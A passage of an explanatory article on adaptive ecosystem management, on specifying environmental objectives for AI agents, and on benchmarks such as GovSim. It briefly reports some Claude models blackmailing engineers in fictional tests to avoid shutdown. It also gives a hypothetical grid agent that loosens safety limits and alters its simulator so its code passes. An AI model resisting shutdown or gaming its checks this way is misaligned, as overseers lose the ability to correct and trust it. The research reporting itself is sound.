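### Adaptive management elsewhere

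Few other programmes have done as well. In 2007 Walters reviewed more than 100 attempts to apply adaptive management, including efforts to restore desert fish and protect the Great Barrier Reef. Most had failed, in that nobody carried out the planned experiment. Walters blamed underfunded monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a lack of people willing to do the long, hard work of running such a programme.

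Martin Westgate, Gene Likens and David Lindenmayer reached a similar conclusion in a 2013 review. They searched for articles on adaptive management and found more than 1,300, but only 61 claimed to describe it in practice. Those 61 articles covered 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data. Other projects may have done good work without publishing it, but without published data, other people cannot check whether managers learned anything or changed what they did as a result.

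The duck programme had several advantages that would be hard to reproduce. The first was good population data. Aircrews had counted breeding ducks for decades before 1995, and the 2024 estimate of mid-continent mallards had a standard error of only about 4 percent. By contrast, nobody had counted China's sparrows before people began killing them, and nobody monitored the rosy wolfsnail releases.

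Feedback also comes quickly, because mallards breed every year and a survey follows each season. On Macquarie Island, the rabbits' effect on two albatross species appeared more than four years after rabbit numbers peaked, and burrowing seabirds will need decades to recover, so a manager who revised the plan there every year would mostly be reacting to noise.

Mistakes with ducks are usually recoverable. If the Service allows too much hunting, it can shorten the next season it has not yet set, and the mallards can recover by breeding. Nobody could reverse the spread of shrimp into Flathead Lake. Adaptive management is therefore a poor safeguard for a permanent release unless managers can first learn enough from cages, quarantine or an isolated site.

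The Service also has only four rules to compare, and they differ mainly in how many ducks hunters may shoot. A lake manager, by contrast, could change the water level, the nutrients, the fishing rules and the stocking of several species at the same time. Five such measures with only three settings each would give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, far too many to try one per year.

Finally, the duck programme has an institution that outlasts the people in it. The Service has to issue hunting rules every year whether or not it learns anything, so nobody has to revive the project for the decision to recur. Its working group held its 35th meeting in 2023. The members were willing to reconsider how often to set the rules and how complicated the process should be, but they would not give up annual monitoring or cooperation between governments, among other things. Some regretted that nobody had tied the programme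 more firmly to a commitment to pay for the surveys.

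## Specifying an environmental goal for an AI agent

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has changed its objective for mallards several times. An AI agent pursues whatever objective its designers give it, and if they leave something out, the objective gives the agent no reason to protect it. Researchers have proved, under certain assumptions, how much damage such omissions can do, and have proposed several ways to limit it.

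### Fixed objectives

The usual way to build AI, which Russell calls the standard model, is for people to define an objective and the machine to find the best way to achieve it. He considers this a mistake outside games and laboratories, because nobody can write down everything they care about. More capable machines make the problem worse, since they find more ways to score well at the expense of whatever the objective leaves out.

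Russell, talking with Pomeroy in *The promises and perils of AI*, imagined asking a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine finds an efficient chemical reaction that also consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate. If the designers revise the objective to protect oxygen, the reaction may poison the fish instead. If they also protect the fish, it may kill the seaweed. The example shows that patching an objective is unreliable because each patch protects only what people have already thought of.

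The argument also applies to organisations. The NZ Herald quotes Russell comparing the fossil fuel industry to an AI system whose fixed objective is profit.

A person who takes an instruction usually knows that it is incomplete. Russell gives the example of a house painter who asks before taking down the drainpipes. He told Pomeroy that AI systems lacked this ability because their designs required a complete objective. That claim is out of date for language models, which can ask for clarification. But an agent that only maximises a score still has no reason to ask about anything the score omits.

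### What happens to the features left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this worry mathematically. It describes the world by a list of features that people value. The designer can put only some of these features in the agent's objective, and the agent then changes the world step by step to raise its score, within the limits of what is possible.

Take an invented lake that people judge by its fishing (*F*), its plankton (*P*) and its waterbirds (*B*). They value the three equally, so the lake's total worth is

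*U* = *F* + *P* + *B*.

The lake has limited food and space, so the scores must also satisfy

*F*² + *P*² + *B*² ≤ 300.

Because of the squares, each further gain in one feature requires giving up more of the others. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same kind of formulas for a website that recommends content.) Someone tells the agent to improve the fishing, so its objective contains only *F*.

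| Stage | Fishing | Plankton | Birds | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 10 | 14 | 26 |
| Balanced lake | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Few birds | 14 | 10 | 2 | 26 |
| Fishing only | 17.3 | 0 | 0 | 17.3 |

At first the agent opens some quiet bays to anglers. This displaces some birds, but the better fishing is worth more than their loss. Then it drives away most of the remaining birds because they eat fish. Finally it packs the lake with hatchery fish, which eat all the plankton and then live on pellets. The fishing improves in every row, but the lake as a whole gets worse after the second row.

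Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's changes settle at a final state, every feature omitted from its goal ends at its lowest possible level. If any birds remained, the agent could remove a few more to gain a little more fishing.

Their second theorem gives two conditions under which total worth eventually falls below any given level. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the loss occurs whichever features the designer picks and whatever route the agent takes. In the invented lake, no score can fall below zero, so the loss stops at 17.3. It would be larger if people thought losing the last birds was much worse than losing the same number from a large flock.

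The theorem concerns an agent that optimizes indefinitely, but a real agent might run out of time or money around the point shown in the second row. Many lakes also have problems that an agent could fix without harming anything, such as a leaking sewage pipe, so the trade-offs may begin late. A NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) similarly questioned how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

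Updating the objective can prevent the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the value people get from a little more of it, divided by how much of the world's limited capacity that uses up. In the lake, the sensitivity of fishing is 1/(2*F*), where *F* is the fishing score, and the same formula applies to plankton and birds. At the start, the sensitivities are 0.25 for fishing, 0.05 for plankton and 0.036 for birds, so improving the fishing is a sensible instruction. When all three scores reach 10, the sensitivities are equal, and people should stop the agent or change its objective.

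For this to work, people must see the state of all the features, react before the agent has changed much, and remain able to interrupt it. If harm takes years to appear, as it did for Macquarie Island's albatrosses, the agent would have to act very slowly.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent is efficient, meaning it sacrifices an omitted feature only when doing so improves something in its objective. Without this assumption, the safest policy in the model is to switch the agent off immediately. Several historical interventions were not efficient in this sense. Cane toads, for example, killed quolls and monitor lizards without clearly increasing sugar production. The assumption is demanding, because an agent with a poor model of its lake could also cause harm that brings no benefit.

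Adding more features to the objective can also go wrong if some of them matter mainly as means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can lead an agent to keep pursuing it instead of the end. Suppose a big harvest scores 100 points, but the lake then takes 24 years to recover, during which the agent scores nothing, so harvesting averages 4 points a year. If the designers also award 5 points for every year with a full spawning stock, because harvests depend on it, the agent scores highest by never letting anyone fish.

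### How much a safe objective must contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a wider range of objectives. The paper calls an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. The paper's agent knows its environment and picks the plan with the highest expected score. The designer must write the objective before the agent learns about the environment and cannot revise it afterwards.

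Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an outcome much worse than an agent that knows nothing would produce. They set the threshold between two baselines. In the first, an agent acts without any information about the world or about what people want, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. In the second, which they expect to be far worse, a highly capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to what people want and rearranges the world to suit it.

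Their main theorem gives the least information that a safe objective must contain about what people want. In simplified notation,

information in bits ≥ (1/*p*) × *d*(*v*, *q*),

where

*d*(*v*, *q*) = *v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂[(1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*)].

Here *v* is the safety threshold, *q* is roughly how well things turn out under an unrelated objective, and *d* increases with the gap between them. A capable agent that tries to reach a particular future has some chance of succeeding, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest such chance for any future is *p*. When *p* is small, the agent probably cannot reach any single good future the designer describes, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

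With *v* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.001, *d* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. The theorem alone therefore does not show that safe objectives are impractical. Marklund and colleagues conclude that they are because they estimate that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes to choose from.

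Those estimates may be right for a complete record of everything an agent will observe. But the theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, so an agent that learned that people dislike a lake with no birds would learn nothing about how they value a lake with one bird. Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the number of groups could still be enormous. However, they still treat the groups as unrelated, and people's preferences about lakes probably follow much broader patterns.

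Marklund and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the agent's competence. They imagine an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent making random changes would be less dangerous because its code would rarely be accepted.

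In ecosystems, however, ignorance can also be dangerous. Queensland's entomologists knew little about what cane toads would do there, and the 101 they imported were enough to start an invasion. Random actions that are fairly safe for a robot that cannot stand up are much riskier for an agent that can release living things.

### Why a limited agent can do better

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even if the designer can convey very little about what people want, there is usually some objective and some level of optimization that together improve on acting without information. They limit the agent by penalising it for moving away from a baseline way of behaving. The probability that it chooses a plan is then proportional to

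baseline probability × exp(*λ* × score),

where a higher *λ* means stronger optimization.

Suppose the managers of the invented lake leave it as it is 60 percent of the time, choose the balanced plan 39.9 percent of the time, and choose the fishing-only plan 0.1 percent of the time. The agent starts from these habits and scores each plan by the fishing it would provide.

| *λ* | Chance of balanced lake | Chance of fishing-only lake | Average total worth |
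|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9% | 0.1% | 27.6 |
| 0.3 | 86% | 1.9% | 29.3 |
| 1 | 21% | 79% | 20.0 |

A little optimization favours the balanced lake because it would improve the fishing and managers already choose it fairly often. Stronger optimization eventually favours the extreme plan, even though managers rarely choose it. Developers use related methods when they keep a language model close to its original behaviour during later training, or stop that training early.

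The theorem does not specify which *λ* the designer should choose. In this example, finding a good *λ* requires knowing the total worth of each lake, which is missing from the objective. A tighter limit also reduces the benefit of having a capable agent.

### Asking people before acting

Russell's alternative to a fixed objective is an agent that is uncertain about what people want and learns it from them. Researchers study this as an assistance game, in which an agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which only the person knows. The agent starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have, and updates these probabilities as it observes the person's choices, requests and commands.

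Suppose the lake agent has reached the balanced lake and is considering driving off most of the birds. Fishing would rise by 4 points and birds would fall by 8. The agent thinks it equally likely that people value birds as much as fishing or not at all. The plan's net worth, *u*, is therefore either −4 or +4, with an average of 0. If the agent asks first, it can go ahead when the answer is +4 and stop when it is −4, which gives an average of 2. In general,

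E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0),

where E means the average over what the agent thinks possible. The left side is the value of letting a well-informed person decide, and the right side is the value of the agent's own best guess. By the same reasoning, an uncertain agent has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off.

The agent gains less from asking as it becomes more confident. If it is 90 percent sure that people do not value birds, asking raises the average score only from 3.2 to 3.6. It would skip the question if asking lowered the score by more than 0.4 points. If it is certain, it gains nothing by asking, even if it is wrong. The guarantees that Russell describes therefore depend on the agent starting with suitable probabilities. They also require that it can still learn, because an agent that could never get more evidence would do just as well with a fixed objective that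 gave birds half the weight of fishing.

People can tell the agent what they value, but they may not know what a plan will do. Montana's fisheries managers would probably have approved introducing the shrimp that ruined Flathead Lake's kokanee fishery, because they expected the shrimp to help. Deferring to people helps correct a wrong goal, but it may do little to correct a wrong model of the ecosystem unless the agent also explains its forecast and how uncertain it is.

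Learning preferences from behaviour is difficult too. Russell points out that a machine watching someone lose at chess might conclude that the person wanted to lose. Similarly, an agent that watched anglers overfish a lake might conclude that they wanted the fish gone. People's preferences also change, and an agent could make its job easier by influencing them. If the birds disappeared slowly enough, a new generation of anglers might not object.

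### Penalties for side effects

Designers can make an agent avoid unnecessary changes without first finding out which changes people mind. In the simplest version, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, the agent must leave every feature outside its objective unchanged, so any improvement in its score is a real improvement.

This is safe in the model, but it may achieve nothing. The invented lake starts with plankton at 10 and birds at 14. If both stay fixed, fishing cannot rise above √(300 − 100 − 196) = 2, its current level. The agent cannot reach the balanced lake because that would mean losing some birds.

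A softer rule charges the agent for side effects without forbidding them:

score = gain in fishing − *λ* × (change in plankton + change in birds),

with both changes counted as positive numbers. Here *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

| Plan | *λ* = 0.25 | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the lake alone | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Balanced lake | 7 | **4** | −4 |
| Few birds | 9 | 0 | −24 |
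| Fishing only | **9.3** | −8.7 | −56.7 |

The agent picks the option with the highest score in each column, shown in bold. It still ruins the lake when the penalty is weak, and it does nothing when the penalty is strong.

This rule still requires a list of side effects, and designers often don't know what to list. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli set out in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), tries to avoid that. It gives the agent a set of other goals, which can be arbitrary, and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score for an action *a* is

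*R*(*a*) − *λ* × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|,

where *R* is the reward for the main task and *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal *i* after taking the action or after doing nothing. For example, one of the other goals might be to have many birds. Scaring some birds away for a week would barely affect the agent's ability to achieve it later, whereas killing the last breeding pair would affect it greatly. The method therefore tends to discourage irreversible changes, even if nobody has told the agent what people value. But if none of the goals depends on birds, even indirectly, killing the last pair costs the agent nothing.

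A further difficulty is deciding what counts as doing nothing. Suppose the reeds where the birds nest are dying. Without help, the bird score will fall from 14 to 6 in ten years. The size of the side effect depends on the comparison:

| What the agent does | Change from today's lake | Change from the lake left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reeds, and birds fall to 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Replants the reeds, and birds stay at 14 | 0 | 8 |

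If the penalty compares the result with the lake left alone, the agent is penalized for saving the birds. It could even drive off 8 points' worth of birds itself without penalty, since the lake would have lost them by year ten anyway. If the comparison is with today's lake, the agent has a reason to save the birds, but also to resist changes that people would welcome. In British Columbia, such an agent would have had a reason to keep sea otters from returning.

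Even inaction can be hard to define when people already manage a place. On Macquarie Island, rangers released a rabbit virus every year. Doing nothing could mean continuing the releases or stopping them, and the choice greatly affected the vegetation.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn that avoiding effects on a large and unknown set of features is itself a hard problem. Almost every useful action in a lake affects something else through the food web, so the penalty has to distinguish acceptable effects from serious ones. People would still have to choose *λ* and the comparison, and these choices depend on their values.

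### Target ranges

Designers can also give the agent a range to reach for each feature instead of asking for as much as possible. The agent's score is then the total amount by which the features miss their ranges:

miss = Σ max(0, *L*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ − *H*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is the value of feature *i*, and *L*ᵢ and *H*ᵢ are the lower and upper limits. Suppose people want fishing between 8 and 12, and plankton and birds both at 8 or more. The lake starts with a miss of 6 because the fishing is too poor. The balanced lake has a miss of 0, so the agent cannot improve its score by going further. The lake with few birds has a miss of 8, and the fishing-only lake has a miss of 21.3.

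Ranges avoid one assumption behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, that more of a listed feature always scores better. But the result still depends on which features people include. If they set a range only for fishing, a lake with scores of 10 for fishing, 14 for plankton and 2 for birds would still meet the goal. The agent would have no reason to keep increasing the fish once it reached the range, but it could still get there by driving off birds.

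Because of natural variation, an agent that has to hold fishing between 8 and 12 every year might never be certain of success. If it maximises the probability of staying in range, it may take drastic steps to raise that probability from 95 to 99 percent, such as removing every predator or trying to stop the lake's normal cycles. A designer can limit this by accepting a 95 percent chance of success, or by judging the agent on the average over several years.

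Someone also has to choose the limits. As with the threshold for closing the mallard season, a lake authority could face pressure to set the lower limit for birds where it would cause anglers the least trouble.

### Limits on allowed actions

The last approach restricts what the agent may do. It chooses the best plan from a permitted set *A*,

plan = the member of *A* with the highest score,

and cannot use any other plan however well it would score. For the lake, *A* might include setting catch limits, opening bays outside the nesting season and changing the water level slightly. It would exclude releasing species, poisoning anything or disturbing nests.

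Suppose the permitted actions can raise fishing from 2 to 6 while birds fall from 14 to 12 and plankton stays at 10. Total worth rises from 26 to 28, which is less than the balanced lake's 30, but the agent can no longer carry out the fishing-only plan. The limits block that plan even if the agent's objective is badly incomplete, because they apply whether or not the objective accounts for the harm. A rule against releasing species would also have prevented the introductions of toads, wolfsnails and shrimp, even if the managers had been just as confident.

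Such rules also block useful actions. Clearing Macquarie Island of rabbits and rodents required poison and a virus. A ban on releasing species would have kept out the moth that cleared prickly pear from large areas of Australia. One compromise is to let the agent propose these actions but require people to approve them after separate tests, much as US regulators review insects before they are released to control weeds.

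A series of permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden result. If the agent may open one bay to boats each year, it can eventually open every bay and leave the birds nowhere to nest. The designer needs to limit the total change as well as each action. If the agent can send messages or hire contractors, it might also get other people to do what it may not do itself. The release plan for tamarisk beetles was meant to keep them out of a river, but a county government moved them there. An agent's plan could fail in a similar way even without any intent to evade the rules.

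These limits work best when they are enforced by restricting the agent's access. An agent without access to a dam's controls cannot open the dam, whereas an instruction not to open it works only if the agent obeys.

### Principles instead of a score

The models above mostly assume that an agent has a numerical objective, but people usually give a language model its goals in words. Developers train it on large amounts of text, then train it further with examples, human judgements and written principles. Anthropic explains how its Claude models should act, and why, in a document it calls a constitution. A user can then add an instruction such as "look after this lake".

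This reduces the problem of omitted features. The instruction does not mention birds, but the model has learned from many texts that people care about birds on lakes, and it can ask how much these particular people care. It still has no agreed way to weigh birds against fish. An operator might also reward the model for a measure such as the annual catch, which would bring back the problem of the incomplete score.

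Marklund and colleagues intend their theorem to cover objectives derived from human feedback or a constitution. But they acknowledge that, after training, a model is not explicitly maximising such an objective while people use it. They leave for future research whether the model might behave as if it were maximising one, and when that would be dangerous.

Much therefore depends on whether good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this in older Claude models. In earlier tests, some models placed in fictional dilemmas had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about the constitution and on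 stories of AI systems behaving well also helped.

Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A developer who trained an agent only on lake problems might get good results on lake tests without finding out how it would manage a forest. The study's success with advice and explanations suggests that teaching an agent the reasons for a rule can help more than training it on the answers. But many conservation decisions lack the fairly clear wrong answer that a dilemma about shutdown has.

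Other kinds of training may carry over less well, perhaps changing a model's behaviour only in situations similar to its training examples. For now, a written environmental principle is a reason to expect better behaviour, but the agent still needs limits on what it can do.

### Goals for the whole planet

Some proposals would give AI an environmental purpose on a much larger scale. *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney et al., 2025) proposes that people guide the development and use of AI towards planetary stability. This addresses a real problem, because an AI system can serve its user well while adding to environmental damage that affects everyone else.

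However, "planetary stability" is another stewardship goal when given to an agent as an instruction. It does not specify how to weigh one region's losses against another's gains, who may revise the objective when people disagree, or whether stability means preserving present conditions or restoring earlier ones. The last question is a larger-scale version of the problem of choosing a baseline for measuring side effects.

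Measurable limits would make the goal more precise. Earth scientists have proposed planetary boundaries, including limits on climate change, biodiversity loss and the flow of phosphorus. A designer could treat these as target ranges. But an agent can't determine from a global phosphorus limit how much should enter one lake, and in some lakes, such as Kootenay, extra phosphorus may help the fish.

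## How AI agents perform when they manage resources and ecosystems

Researchers have tested AI agents on simplified resource-management tasks, such as sharing a fishery, managing a forest and choosing which parts of the sea to protect. The tests use simulations or written scenarios, and the agents usually get accurate information about how the resource behaves, which Queensland's entomologists and Montana's fisheries managers never had. An agent with a suitable goal and accurate information can still ruin the resource if it lacks the ability to work out what to do or to carry it out.

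### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test, a game for language models called GovSim. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, learn what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. The game lasts 12 months. Two variants use the same arithmetic but replace the fish, one with grass for sheep and the other with clean water in a river.

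From a full lake, the agents can take 50 tons a month forever, or 10 tons each. The lake is unforgiving if they take slightly more. Suppose each agent tries to catch 12 tons:

| Month | Fish at the start | Caught | Fish after breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Most of the 15 models never reached the end of a game, and many emptied the lake in the first month. The best model, GPT-4o, lasted all 12 months in 53.3 percent of its games. Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures to weak reasoning about the long-term effects of a catch. This fits their finding that survival improved when they prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone fished the same way. Letting agents talk to each other also reduced overuse by 21 percent.

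In one variant, an agent's goal affected the outcome. After three months, a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare joined four GPT-4o agents. Survival fell to 33.3 percent, although in some games the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

### Later versions of the game

Newer models do not automatically do better. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim with Qwen3.5-35B, a 2026 model, and did not let the agents talk. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the resource lasted an average of 26.5 percent of the 12 months. Telling each agent to work out first whether the group was competing for the same resource, and if so how to divide it, raised the average to 85.2 percent without any training.

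The model therefore had much of the ability it needed but did not use it without prompting. The researchers' instructions also supplied part of the solution by telling agents to divide a contested resource into shares. Asking agents to predict each other's behaviour helped much less. One such method scored 16.4 percent, worse than ordinary reasoning, apparently because an agent that expects the others to overfish has a reason to fish first.

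Electing a leader also helped agents manage a shared fishery in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026). Candidates proposed a fishing policy and the other agents voted. The winner saw everyone's true catch and reported on it to the group. Groups with elected leaders survived 128.6 percent longer and scored 55.4 percent higher on social welfare, even though the fish grew back at a rate that varied randomly from month to month.

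Results differ when a leader can take an unlimited amount of the shared resource. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool of $120 that doubled each round. In one version, the agents had equal power. In the others, a leader moved last and could take either up to $30 or everything that was left. The table gives the percentage of games in which the pool lasted 12 rounds, based on five games per entry.

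| Model | Equal power | Leader limited to $30 | Leader with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The game in the first column is easier than GovSim because agents earn money each round from whatever they leave in the pool, which rewards restraint immediately. GPT-4o also scores 100 on it, so the high scores in this column are not evidence that agents have improved since 2024.

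The unlimited leaders hurt themselves along with everyone else. An agent's payoff each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains at the end. Suppose the other three take $27 in total. A leader who grabs the remaining $93 earns 31 once, and the game ends. A leader who takes $33 leaves $60, which doubles back to $120, and earns

33/3 + 60/4 = 26

every round, or 312 over the whole game. The models could do this kind of reasoning when asked. All six scored at least 92 percent on questions comparing a large immediate take with a sustainable strategy. GPT-4o-mini also answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly, but its pools collapsed in the first round under an unlimited leader.

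A model's correct quiz answers were therefore poor evidence that it would act on them. GPT-5 lost the pool in every game when the leader could take any amount, and kept it in every game when the leader's take was limited. This supports restricting an agent's actions as well as its goal, though the same limit did not stop GPT-4o-mini from losing the pool.

### When there is not enough for everyone

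Restraint is harder when agents need more than the resource can supply. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve that refills fastest at an intermediate level, as many fish stocks do. The agents were instructed to keep their own electricity running. They could store energy, contribute to the reserve or reduce their demand, but they couldn't communicate.

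GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than the fastest refill rate. When demand was 10 or 20 percent above that rate, all three drew too much. At 20 percent, the reserve dropped below its most productive level by rounds 5 to 7, and the agents then had less electricity.

The agents could have avoided this. The researchers calculated that purely selfish users would sustain the reserve if they valued electricity in the next round at 95 percent of electricity now. The agents behaved as if they cared much less about the future. Protecting the reserve would have served their goal even though the goal didn't include it, so the main cause was poor planning. Agents that could talk to each other might have done better.

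In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents govern a GovSim lake by writing laws as short computer programs and voting on them. Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish per round, and an agent that ran out of savings dropped out permanently. A game counted as a success if it reached round 12 without any agent starving. The results cover eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with 40 games in each condition.

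| Final size of the lake | Sustainable catch | Catch needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Even the improvement in the large lake could be chance, because it is not statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons. The near-total failure in the smaller lakes is much clearer. In the smallest, a full lake can supply exactly the 28 units that four agents need, so expelling one member early could save the rest. Agents often proposed this, but only 1.6 percent of proposed laws to expel a named member passed.

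In a controlled replay of one such law, agents cast 8.3 percent of their votes in favour when the ballot named the member to be expelled. They cast 54.7 percent in favour when the expulsion was delayed and the ballot named nobody, although most voters mentioned the expulsion in their reasons. In the smallest lake, adding one sentence about duty to the community raised agents' willingness to vote for their own removal to 91 percent, while a sentence about self-interest reduced it to 2.5 percent.

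The agents found a remedy and then refused to expel a member, which many people would also refuse to do, so it would be harsh to put all of this down to weak ability. The game gave them two aims, saving the group and keeping every member, but didn't rank them. British Columbia's sea otters pose a similar conflict between aims. An operator would want people's priorities to decide which aim comes first, but in this experiment the outcome depended heavily on the wording of a ballot.

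Starting the group with 100 units of savings raised the success rate in the smallest lake from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, mostly because agents shared the savings and expelled almost nobody. Extended reasoning also raised it to 27.5 percent, but agents expelled members in every successful game. None of these games included the strongest models of late 2026, so the results don't show whether those models would still fail.

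### Learning when to stop

An agent with a target range still has to learn to stay inside it. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) tested this with a simulated creature on a grid of 25 squares. In one test, the creature scores points for eating. In another, it also loses points when its stomach is too empty or too full. In a third, food grows back more slowly as it becomes scarce, and never returns once it is gone.

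| Agent | Eating without limit | Keeping food in range | Food that grows back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 0.64 |
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 | 9.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | 1.05 |
| Best trained agent in each test | 19.88 | −90.68 | 4.67 |

The trained agents learned by trial and error over about a million steps. They and GPT-4o-mini could find food almost perfectly, but they were no better than random at keeping their intake within the target range. Trained agents did somewhat better when the layout never changed, but even the best scored −72.91. The scoring penalised eating too much as well as too little, so the goal was suitable and the agents failed to learn from it. The total scores don't separate the two penalties, but agents this good at finding food most likely ate too much.

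When food had to grow back, the agent that moved randomly scored best. It took so long to find its first meal that food had spread across the map by then. Being better at finding food lowered the scores of agents that did not plan for regrowth, including the one that followed hand-written rules.

These results are weak evidence about current language models, because GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and had a single trial of each test, with one practice round. But they show that giving an agent the right range is not enough if it learns to pursue only the easy part of the score.

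### Environmental choices under pressure

Language models usually pick the environmentally sound answer to a simple dilemma. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) tested whether they still do so when an operator pressures them to do otherwise. Each scenario offers at least one option that is good for people and nature, and at least one that does irreversible harm for a quick gain. The pressure rises over six levels, which include a performance target, an order to treat one measure as the only goal, a threat to decommission the model and an instruction to ignore side effects.

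The open model Qwen3-30B chose irreversible harm about 25 percent of the time, averaged over the levels. The researchers trained three versions of it on additional documents, including adapted World Bank evaluations of real projects, and the rate fell to between 0.4 and 8.6 percent. They also tried a system prompt that told the model to use warm language about sustainability but base its decisions on the business figures. With that prompt, the original model chose harm 97 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the most robust trained version.

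The most heavily trained of the three versions held up worst, which would be an important warning for developers if confirmed. But each level had only 22 irreversible scenarios, so one answer changes that level's rate by 4.5 percentage points. The gap between trained and untrained models is much larger and more convincing. Northen and Wang work at Bioaligned Labs, which develops this kind of training, so an independent test would help.

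In these scenarios, the harmful choices came mostly from the narrow goal the operator imposed. The best of 21 current models choose harm so rarely that the test can't distinguish between them, so newer models have largely overcome the problem on this measure. But the test always lists the harmful option among the model's choices, whereas Montana's managers stocked shrimp without knowing that it would do harm.

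### Carbon and permafrost in a simulated forest

Other researchers use reinforcement learning to train an agent for one environmental task. The agent tries actions in a simulator and uses the scores to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

*BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) simulates northern forests in which an agent manages a stand of trees for 50 years. Each year the agent can plant or thin trees and change the share of conifers. The agent's goals are to store carbon and to keep the permanently frozen ground below (permafrost) from thawing.

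The goals conflict in complicated ways. Dense conifers store a lot of carbon, but their dark needles absorb heat in summer. They also catch snow before it reaches the ground, which lets winter cold into the soil and helps the permafrost. Leafless deciduous trees reflect more sunlight in spring but let deep snow build up, and the snow keeps the soil warm. The score for each year is

*w* × carbon score + (1 − *w*) × permafrost score,

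where *w* is the importance that the user gives to carbon. The permafrost score penalises warming 2.5 times as heavily as it rewards cooling, because thaw is often irreversible.

| Method | Average total score |
|---|---|
| Training that skips some sites | 8.5 |
| Standard training (PPO) | 4.7 |
| Fixed rule: keep 1,000 trees per hectare | 4.3 |
| Fixed rule: all conifers | 4.1 |
| Standard training (EUPG) | 1.7 |
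| No change in tree density | −2.5 |

One standard training method barely beat a simple forestry rule, and the other did worse. The better method's overall score of 4.7 combines a carbon score of 7.8 with a permafrost score of only 1.5. Agents that trained on permafrost alone made little or no progress.

The score included both the carbon and permafrost goals. The agents learned the carbon goal because trees add carbon steadily and visibly, while the effects on frozen soil are delayed and noisy. Human managers are also tempted to concentrate on whatever responds quickly.

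The most successful method let the agent skip some sites during training. Dsouza and colleagues think this helped by avoiding sites where the two goals pulled the learning in opposite directions. They may be right, but the method ranked sites by an arbitrary formula, so it is not obvious why it would skip those sites. The researchers also trained only one agent per method for this comparison. They say the simulator needs calibration against field data before anyone uses it for real decisions. Errors in its model of the forest would then become a risk too, because an agent can learn to exploit them.

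### Planning marine reserves for bad futures

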